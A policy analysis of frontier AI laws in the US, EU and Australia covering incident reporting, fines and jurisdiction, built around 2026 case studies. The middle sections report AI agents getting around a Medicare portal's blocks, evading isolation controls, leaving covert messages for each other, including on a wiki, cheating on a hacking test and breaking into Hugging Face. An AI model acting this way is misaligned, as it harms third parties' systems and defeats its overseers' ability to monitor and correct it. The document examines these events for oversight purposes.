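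The EU's requirement to protect a model's physical infrastructure comes closer to regulating data centres, but it too applies to the developer. A developer that rents chips in someone else's data centre therefore depends on the security its contract provides. Large developers can probably negotiate good terms, but smaller ones may have to accept the cloud company's standard terms.

SB 53's chapter on cloud computing is meant to supply computing power, not regulate it. If the legislature provides the money, the chapter sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud for research.

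A cloud company can still report a critical safety incident through the channel that all three states must provide for the public. Regulators must review reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public. A developer in New York may also argue that someone else, possibly its cloud company, was responsible for the harm.

### What the authorities do with a report

California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from public records laws. The public will see only annual reports of anonymised, combined information, which California must produce from January 2027, New York from January 2028 and Illinois from January 2029. If few companies report incidents, even anonymised figures may identify them, so regulators may publish very little.

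The same incident could interest several states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of the state's financial regulator and may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion.

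Sharing is less attractive to the company that wrote the report, because none of the three acts has the kind of limited-use protection that Australia's parliamentary committee proposed. In Illinois, the report goes to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for a penalty. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to its attorney general. An incident is not in itself an offence under these acts, but an honest report of one may show that the company broke its own framework.

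### Fines

The maximum fines are small for the companies that would pay them. The imaginary large laboratory described earlier has annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $2.3 million an hour. California's maximum of $1 million for a violation equals 26 minutes of that revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals 79 minutes. Several violations would bring a larger total fine, though the acts do not specify how to count them. A company sued by the state could also lose customers and investors.

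All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty sections of the three acts cover only large ones. A start-up with revenue of $50 million could train a frontier model, fail to report that the model had injured someone, and owe no fine under any of the acts, though other laws might still apply to the injury. The legislatures may have wanted to spare small companies, but as a result, fines cannot be used to enforce one of the few duties those companies have.

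New York and Illinois also prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the penalty for ignoring it is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed. The fees may matter more than the fines, because both states charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, so neither regulator depends on taxpayers to pay its staff.

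By comparison, withdrawing a model from the market threatens the revenue itself. The Commission has the power to do this, unlike the American regulators. That power is also harder to use, because withdrawing a popular model would affect every business that had built a product on it.

### Room for a federal law

When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. No federal law had overridden New York's law by late November, when National Law Review was still advising developers to prepare for it to take effect on 1 January.

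Each state's act lets the regulator accept compliance with a federal rule instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule also breaks the state law.

California's exchange covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish a safety framework there. New York's has the same limit, but the developer must also send the state a copy of each federal report when it files the original.

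Illinois goes further by accepting compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but it sets stricter conditions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the federal rules would need equivalent requirements for incident reporting, independent audits and reducing catastrophic risk. The act also requires the federal audits to examine incident reporting, which its own audits barely cover. A federal law that copied SB 53 word for word would not qualify, because it would not require audits.

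These clauses apply only if Congress leaves the state laws in force. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A weak federal law that overrode the state laws could therefore leave developers with fewer duties than they have now, despite the state laws' provisions on equivalence.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including through fines, on 2 August 2026. Later that month, its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. 24 August is more likely, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported on the requests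 by 26 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of questions from the European Commission. The set on safety and security covered how developers protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

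The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked them for those summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with copyright law, so the figure of 30 is a poor measure of how many developers it is questioning about safety.

The companies may not have had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests "legally binding", but Mätzler says that these were headed "Simple request for information". For AI systems, as distinct from models, a company may ignore a simple request, according to Mondaq, though the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading reply. Penalties under a formal decision are wider and also cover incomplete answers. For models, Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require documents and other information, and each request must warn of possible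 fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Either way, a developer that refused would risk having the Commission evaluate its model directly.

The requests followed several security incidents at large AI laboratories. In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment. At the time, the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about testing their models itself. A month later the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Virkkunen insisted that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape human control. She mentioned a scientific panel of 60 experts, whose recommendations the Commission can draw on.

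A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law, and by mid-October the Commission had announced no violation or penalty as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. So far, the European law has let a regulator ask detailed questions, but it is not yet clear what happens to a developer whose answers are unsatisfactory.

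### California and New York

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers publish their frameworks, so anyone can compare them with the ten subjects in the act. Outsiders cannot easily check whether developers report every incident, because the reports are confidential and only the attorney general can sue. The first annual summary should at least show whether the state has received any reports.

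New York has spent the autumn preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. DIGIT will receive the incident reports and can impose the daily fines for failing to register, but larger penalties require a lawsuit by the attorney general. A spokesperson declined to give details of how the state would deal with companies that do not register.

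## Which duties would have caught the 2026 AI agent incidents

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. One agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and a group of agents broke into the AI repository Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered its part in both incidents only afterwards, so they are a good test of who should have a legal duty to watch for such events and report them.

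### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, says the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to Services Australia's Medicare portal, which researchers use to look up aggregated figures. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way in, read both public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server.

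The direct harm seems to have been slight. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

Reports differ slightly on the dates, mainly because eastern Australia is 17 hours ahead of California. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in Australia, which was 18 June in California. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* says OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while Information Age says the company's security team had recorded it by 12 August. The time difference probably explains this too. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, which was 9 September in California.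 The email came just under 83 days after the breach, not 84 as TechRadar reports, because TechRadar used the Californian date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.

In Australian time, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it. It emailed the report to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. A law with a reporting deadline could have shortened the 29-day delay, and one that named the right recipient could have prevented most of the nine-day delay. To discover the breach sooner, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its tests better.

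### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June OpenAI was training several new research models that it did not plan to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that on 12 May agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on an internal service, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests.

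By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. They were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI reported that its models had concluded some tasks might be impossible, and that this appeared to have led them to cheat (Fortune, 2026). The agents searched other companies' systems for answers and broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July.

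Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own network, and on 20 July investigators linked this activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. The date of discovery could therefore be 19 July, if it means discovery of the agents' misconduct, or 20 July, if it means discovery of the link to Hugging Face.

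The July break-in also led OpenAI to the June one, because the company found the Medicare breach while reviewing past tests in response.

### What each possible duty-bearer could have seen

| Duty-bearer | Was it in scope? | What could it have seen? | What would it have had to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the data centre where the agents ran | Only under the rules of the country where the site was | Power use and total network traffic | Nothing, if its own site was secure and running normally |
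| Compute provider | No, because the American proposals never took effect | The customer's name, the chips it used and some traffic patterns | Under those proposals, foreign customers and large training runs, to the US government |
| Party carrying out the training run | In the EU, if the model was above 10^25 FLOP and on its way to the European market | The training run, but not always later tests | The run itself, within two weeks, to the European Commission |
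| Developer as a company | Under SB 53 and Australia's November plan | The agents' actions and written reasoning, if it kept and read the records | The break-in, if it met the definition of an incident |

A single agent researching medical spending uses a negligible share of a large site's electricity. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a data centre operator that measured every customer's power use would have had no reason to pick out this agent. Australia's September proposals would not have helped, because their questions for operators were about energy and water.

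The operator of the site that hosted the Medicare portal is a better candidate. Operators of commercial data centres that mainly serve governments already have to report cyber incidents under Australia's critical infrastructure law. But someone has to notice the incident first, and Services Australia began investigating only after reading OpenAI's email.

A compute provider that checked its customer's identity would have found OpenAI, a well-known company with a lawful purpose. It might have seen traffic to outside websites, but an agent doing research online is supposed to visit them. Some of the July tests were meant to run without internet access. To spot a problem, the provider would have had to know which ones, and the agents' requests left through an internal service that was allowed limited access.

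Providers can also be victims. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an agent took over a customer's application on Modal, another AI cloud platform, and gained a base for later attacks. If Modal had checked that customer's identity, it would have found an innocent company. Hugging Face noticed the break-in three days before OpenAI's alarm, but it was OpenAI that traced the attack to its own agents.

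If a large training run had triggered a duty to notify a regulator, the regulator would have known that OpenAI was building a powerful model. A duty that ended with training would not have covered either break-in, because both happened during evaluations. But the early warnings in May came during training. If the law had required OpenAI to report any unauthorised internet access during a large run, a regulator could have heard about the problem more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

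A test may also be run by a contractor rather than the developer. OpenAI describes a separate case in which the firm Irregular was evaluating an OpenAI model. A mistake in the set-up gave the model internet access, and it got into an outside website. Irregular had not trained the model, so a duty on training runs would not have applied to it. Irregular had also seen related incidents with other developers' models in the same test environment, which none of those developers could have known from its own records. A law could require contractors to report such incidents to the developer at once, and require the developer to report them to the regulator.

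Only OpenAI had records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. It had software that searched this reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI estimates that the current version, which it improved using what it learned from the incident, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Although this estimate is the company's own and benefits from hindsight, it suggests that a duty to monitor internal tests would have done more good than any reporting deadline.

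SB 53 does not clearly contain such a duty. Leaving these tests unmonitored would have broken the law only if OpenAI's published framework had promised to monitor them. The security controls in Australia's November plan would apply at every stage of development, so a regulator could require monitoring directly. OpenAI has since adopted rules that could serve as a model. For the most severe alerts, its staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

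### Whether the Medicare breach counts as an incident

SB 53 was in force in June, and OpenAI is large enough for all of its duties to apply. But the breach almost certainly did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground was deception of the developer, which is reportable even if it causes no harm. The agent got around Services Australia's controls, but there is no published report that it deceived OpenAI.

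The Hugging Face agents come closer to this definition. They evaded controls that OpenAI had built to isolate them and tried to keep their hacking plans secret, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably would not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", so it would have struggled to argue that the risk had not increased. But it made the incident public within two days of its alarm, well within California's 15-day limit. The law could have led to an earlier warning only if what staff saw in late May had counted as discovering an incident, and nothing that serious was apparent then.

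Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Medicare breach does not seem to have led to any of these. The voluntary code that OpenAI signed also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which a company should report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

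The code has already proved hard to apply to other misconduct by OpenAI's agents. Some of them had used a German wiki as a message board, and when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page (Fortune (2026)). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this doesn't fit cleanly into either of the code's categories, security breaches and serious harm. The Medicare case is plainly a security breach, but OpenAI could have argued that it was not a serious one, or that the EU's rules did not apply because they cover unreleased models only in some cases. That second argument would be weaker for Hugging Face, because agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI has released, copied some of the private data there.

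Australia's September conditions for labs training onshore would not have covered a breach by an agent from a lab that trained elsewhere. The timing helps explain this gap, because the consultation opened on 18 September, about a day before the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach.

The November plan would cover frontier AI companies operating in Australia, which surely includes OpenAI. The plan does not yet define an incident, but the Rapid Review's recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), refers to "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The Medicare breach was both, even if it did little damage.

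The table compares what happened with what these laws might have required. The deadlines run from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had recorded the breach. The 72-hour limit for Australia is an assumption based on the limits in New York and Illinois.

| Date (eastern Australia) | What happened | What would have been due |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI had recorded the breach | |
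| 15 August | | Report to Canberra, under a 72-hour limit |
| 17 August | | Report to Brussels, if the code's five-day limit applied |
| 27 August | | Report to California, if SB 53 covered the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate | |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office heard of the breach | |
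| 24 September | Albanese announced it, as Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported | |

A report to Brussels or California would have arrived before OpenAI's email, but it might not have helped Australia, because neither law requires the recipient to warn the victim's government. California's Office of Emergency Services would have received a short, confidential statement, and its staff would have had to realise that a foreign agency needed to know. Australia can be sure of getting a report only if its own law requires one or if it has an agreement with the governments that receive them.

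### Defining an incident by what the model did

Most of these definitions depend on the amount of harm, so they leave out break-ins that do little damage, which makes it harder to learn from near misses. An agent that can get past the defences of a statistics portal might next try a system that holds patient records, and which one it finds first may be a matter of luck. New York's original definition, since replaced, would probably have covered the Hugging Face case as a critical failure of technical controls.

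OpenAI uses a broader test in its own review to decide whom to notify. *What Also Happened*, by thezvi, quotes the criteria. OpenAI starts with cases where its models may have bypassed a third party's security controls or made an online service less available, or where misaligned behaviour had a negative effect on someone else's website. The Medicare breach meets this test because the agent bypassed security controls. A legislature could use similar wording without deciding how much harm should trigger notification.

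A broad definition of a reportable incident produces many reports. OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties under its criteria, and thezvi cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. If 20,000 of them were reportable and each took an hour to read, ten officials working 1,600 hours a year would need 15 months. Australia could ask for a brief first notice of every break-in and a full report only on those its regulator selects.

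### What the incidents leave untested

The Medicare and Hugging Face cases are unusually well documented, but much of what the public knows about them comes from OpenAI. The company let researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but limited them to about a week of events. The researchers relied partly on AI models to analyse the agents' records. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that this analysis often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily. The American congressman Suhas Subramanyam called the incident unprecedented, but said he could not be sure because reporting is still voluntary.

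OpenAI and its largest competitors also have the resources to look for past incidents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A small developer may not have kept transcripts or have the computing power to search them, so a lack of known incidents at small companies is weak evidence that their agents have caused none.

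Data centre operators and compute providers would have contributed little to catching the incidents in June and July, because neither involved a stolen model or a secret training run. That is no reason to drop the duties meant for those risks. If someone carried a drive of weights out of a data centre, the operator's entry records might be the best evidence. A company that hid a large training run would probably not report itself, and the cloud provider's bills might be the only sign of it.

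### Would limited-use protection have brought an earlier report?

Australia's parliamentary committee proposed limited-use protection so that fear of penalties would not discourage honest reports. Such fear might explain why OpenAI waited 29 days to report the Medicare breach after recording it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the parliamentary inquiry a different explanation on 6 October. He said staff had treated the breach as a "technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The company had also been trying to work out a standard for voluntary disclosure. OpenAI has similarly distinguished security incidents from misalignment in its public statements. SiliconANGLE reports that the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack quickly through its ordinary security process, but saw the wiki activity as another example of misbehaviour it had already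 described in its research.

If Kwon's explanation is right, staff needed a clear rule more than they needed protection. A law could have made clear that a break-in by an agent must be reported, to whom and by when. OpenAI's written policy on security flaws it finds in other organisations' systems was no substitute. The policy does not commit OpenAI to strict timelines for making such flaws public, and it is unclear whether staff followed it when they wrote to Services Australia.

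Kwon had a reason to prefer this explanation, since confusion sounds better than a decision to keep quiet. OpenAI also had easier ways to tell the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, about a week before the government was formally told. By then the company had known of the breach for about three weeks. Nothing published shows whether Altman knew.

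However, the legal risk seems to have been small. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Bad publicity was a greater risk to OpenAI, and limited-use protection does not prevent a prime minister from publicly criticising a company.

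Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI had reported a more recent hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, without a legal deadline or the protection that the committee later proposed. This shows a company can report quickly when it wants to, but OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny, and other companies may be less willing when there is less scrutiny. Kwon said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting because it would set "clear expectations". He had also learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

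Protection for companies that report incidents will matter more if Australia creates the new penalties it is considering. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, a report that an agent had broken into a hospital could become evidence that its developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The developer's lawyers might then advise it to say as little as the law allows. HeadTopics says companies that report on time are expected to get some protection. Piper Alderman notes that the Rapid Review's model is Australia's existing protection for incident and vulnerability disclosures.

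The committee's version would leave regulators free to investigate independently, but in a case like Medicare they might find very little. They could tell from the government's server that somebody had broken in, but the evidence of what OpenAI knew, and when, was at OpenAI. If the protection covered everything in the report, it could come close to immunity.

Parliament could avoid this by protecting the contents of a company's incident report while still allowing fines for late reporting. With a 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have kept its protection by sending a partial report by 15 August and adding details later. A first report on 10 September would have been 26 days late, and the regulator could have fined the company for the delay without using anything else in the report.

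## Whether a country can regulate training done abroad

Nobody trains frontier models in Australia yet, so the government has little control over the companies whose agents might break into its systems. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, told the parliamentary inquiry in September that her agency learned of escaped agents largely from the media and voluntary conversations, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026).

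A government's leverage over a developer comes mainly from territory and market access. It can make rules for any site, chips or training run inside its borders. It can also set conditions for companies that want to sell or operate in the country, including conditions on work they do elsewhere. A third source of leverage, the location of a company's headquarters, is available to only a few governments. Belfield includes it when he asks how a government can be sure that frontier models are safe.

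| Target | Leverage needed | What a government can do about training abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Territory | Nothing at a foreign site |
| Compute provider | Territory, or the provider's headquarters | Demand records from its own cloud companies about their foreign sites |
| Training run | Territory during the run, market access afterwards | Ask for records and tests once the developer wants to sell the model |
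| Developer | Market access or headquarters | Set duties for the whole company while it wants to stay in the market |

Belfield describes the American reporting rules of 2023 as covering large foreign computing jobs in data centres that US companies own, so the rules relied partly on where a company has its headquarters. Australia could not rely on headquarters in this way, because its largest cloud suppliers are American.

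Market access gives a government leverage over a training run only when the developer wants to sell the model there, which is usually after the run has ended. The government can then refuse to let an unsafe model in, but it is too late to prevent someone from stealing the weights during training.

### How the EU binds foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, a developer from outside the EU must first give a person or firm inside it a written mandate to act as its authorised representative, unless the model is open source and poses no systemic risk. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documents and met its other obligations, keeps copies of the documents for ten years after the model's launch, and answers questions from the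 Commission's AI Office. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, it must give up the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

This gives the Commission somebody in Europe to deal with, but a representative knows only what the developer shows it and cannot change how the developer trains. The Commission has more leverage through fines, which under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imaginary large laboratory with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, even if only a tenth of its sales are European. Fines are a weaker threat to a company that has no assets in Europe and is willing to leave.

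Some of the Act's requirements also concern the training itself. Computation counts towards the 10^25 threshold wherever the chips are. Developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to Recital 106, this applies wherever the training took place. A developer that trained in Japan would therefore have to respect a French publisher's opt-out if it wanted to sell the model in France. But a recital only guides interpretation, so a court could read the Act more narrowly.

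The EU mostly cannot regulate models that stay inside a foreign company. Recital 97 of the AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before release. If a Californian laboratory spends a year using an unreleased model to write software and design its successor, the Commission has no authority over how the laboratory monitors that model. It can ask questions when the successor goes on sale in Europe, but that is too late to prevent an accident during that year.

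Australia could go further by placing duties on the laboratory itself. If the laboratory already sells a model in Sydney, a law could require it to monitor its unreleased models too. A laboratory that sells nothing in Australia would escape this duty, even if its AI agents hacked into an Australian hospital's systems. The failure-to-prevent offence the government is considering might cover that case, because the harm would occur in Australia. But prosecutors would probably need help from the laboratory's own government to enforce a conviction.

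### Conditions that bind only those who come

Australia's September conditions on onshore training would apply only to companies that came to Australia to train models. Cameron Gifford of the Prime Minister's department told the inquiry that having those companies in the country would allow law enforcement "much easier discussions" with them. *Australian Prime Minister Albanese Seeks To Legislate AI Standards*, a briefing by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, describes the approval process for data centres as the government's leverage.

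That leverage changes once a company builds. A company can choose another country beforehand, but after it has spent billions of dollars on a site, it will accept a new reporting duty rather than abandon the investment. Companies know this, so they have good reason to ask for firm rules before they commit any money.

The government's leverage may also fall again when training ends, because the company can quickly copy the finished model to another country. But the company would still need its Australian site for the next training run, so a threat to withdraw its licence would still matter.

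The condition that security agencies get early access to new models seems unlikely to drive companies away. ASD already has access to the most advanced models available, according to Bradshaw, and developers already let the American and British governments test some models before release. Companies would worry more if Australia could delay a worldwide launch until it had finished its own tests, but neither the committee nor the government has proposed that.

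### What decides where companies train

By 2030, the largest training runs may need more power than most countries could connect quickly. Belfield thought in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by then in a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts. Over a year, that data centre would use 43.8 terawatt-hours, almost two-thirds of what all the EU's data centres used in 2024. The 5-gigawatt figure assumes much more efficient chips than the GB200s in the earlier estimates, which would need about 46 gigawatts to finish such a run in a hundred days.

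A host country also has to be able to import the chips. About 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and the United States restricts their export. Data centres also need permits, as the pause on grid connections in Texas showed.

In Australia, copyright seems to be the main obstacle. Jenna Priestley of the Attorney-General's Department told the inquiry that it was the "key concern" of frontier companies. Some countries have a text-and-data-mining exception, which lets developers copy works for training without asking each owner. The EU's exception allows rights holders to opt out. Mondaq notes that Australia's government has ruled out an exception. In the United States, early rulings have favoured developers, but courts are still hearing the main cases.

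Copyright law normally applies where the copying takes place, so a developer can avoid Australia's rules by training in another country. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports the parliamentary committee's observation that developers already use Australian work overseas without paying for it. Australia could follow the EU and require every developer that sells in Australia to respect rights holders' choices, wherever it trained. Developers would then gain less by training on Australian works abroad, although it would be hard to prove which works a foreign developer had used.

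Most of this evidence comes from people who want to attract training to Australia. None of them named safety tests or incident reports as a reason not to train there, which is mildly reassuring. But the officials spoke on 18 September, the day the consultation on onshore conditions opened, so companies had had little time to object.

### A permit in exchange for legal certainty

*Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia*, published in June 2026, sets out a scheme that combines conditions with an incentive to train AI in Australia. It appeared in The Strategist, the journal of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. The article's author runs Good Ancestors, which devised the scheme.

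A company that wanted to train in Australia would apply for a permit. It would have to:

- pay a fee to the government
- leave out the work of Australian rights holders who opted out
- meet the government's expectations for data centres
- accept other conditions in the national interest

In return, it would get legal certainty that copyright restrictions did not apply to its training, and the government would help it get electricity sooner. The permit would not let it bypass paywalls, so publishers could still sell access to protected material. A separate fund would pay creators, much as Australia already pays authors for sales lost when libraries lend their books, and nobody would have to work out exactly whose writing was in which dataset.

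The case for the permit is that licences alone cannot protect a developer enough. Training uses material from all over the world, so a company that signed every available licence could still be sued by owners it had been unable to find. The government could offer protection from such lawsuits at little direct cost, and ask for early access to models or prompt incident reports in exchange.

The government would keep the power to adjust the permit as technology changed, which would make the offer less attractive to a company that came for legal certainty. A fair compromise might be to fix the copyright terms for several years and leave the safety conditions open to revision.

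The scheme also faces political resistance. An opt-out gives artists some of the control that Albanese promised them in July, but they must opt out themselves, and Senator Pocock's dissenting report opposes opt-outs altogether. The article warns that without the scheme companies may choose the United States, Canada or Japan, but it does not name a company that has threatened to do so. A permit also cannot impose safety conditions on a developer that chooses to train in one of those countries.

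### When access stops overnight

A country that uses market access to regulate training done abroad has to be willing to exclude a company that refuses its conditions. It would then lose models that its hospitals and security agencies may need. In June 2026 Australia briefly lost access to two models for a different reason, an order from the United States government.

On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no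 reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that weaker models could find the same software flaws. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

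National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

The practical harm to Australia was probably small. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still available, so the Australian Academy of Science overstated the loss when it told the inquiry that the controls left the country "without access to frontier AI capability". Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic’s most advanced AI* reports that Australian security agencies had been using an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for only two weeks. They may have kept access to it, because the order named only the two new models. But a hospital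 or bank that had built its systems around Fable 5 would have had no warning.

Defence and ASD officials cited this kind of dependence as a reason to host models in Australia. Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI officer, did not want to rely on offshore technology that someone could turn off on "a bad day". Local hosting would help if an undersea cable broke. But the June order covered foreign nationals everywhere, so Anthropic would have had to block Australians even if it had been running Fable 5 in a Sydney data centre. Only a copy under Australian control could have kept working, and using it might have broken Anthropic's terms or American law.

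Models with published weights are a partial alternative, since a downloaded copy is hard to switch off. The committee's final report recommends helping Australians to adapt such models, according to Piper Alderman. But most of the best ones come from China, and ASPI's *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to them. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" framework for allied access to American models, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), but the US government would still decide who gets access.

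### Whether a developer would leave

The June restrictions are poor evidence that Australia's own rules would drive companies out, because Anthropic wanted to keep serving foreign customers. A developer deciding whether to stay would compare its Australian profits with the extra cost of the Australian rules. If it already publishes a safety framework for California and reports incidents to the EU, sending similar documents to the Australian government costs little. Rules unique to Australia would be more likely to make it leave, especially because the Australian market is small.

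A developer might also stay in a country but offer less there. When the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, some American companies sold deliberately weakened products abroad while others left foreign markets, according to the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled*. If Australia's duties applied to each model separately, a developer could sell only its older models there. Duties on the whole company would remove that option but would give the developer a stronger reason to leave completely.

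The companies' statements so far suggest that they object more to unpredictable bans than to reporting. OpenAI supports compulsory incident reports. When Anthropic protested against the June order, it still accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. Both companies may become less supportive once they see the details of a bill.

### Accepting other countries' evaluations

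Australia's parliamentary committee would rely on the international network of AI safety institutes instead of sending Australian evaluators to laboratories that train abroad. According to Belfield, the network in 2024 included the institutes of the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and several other countries, along with the EU's AI Office.

This would save work, because a developer could undergo one thorough evaluation and send the results to several governments. It would also avoid a problem that the June order exposed. Any Australian evaluators working inside Anthropic would have lost access to the two models because they were foreign nationals. American evaluators could have continued, provided they were allowed to share what they found.

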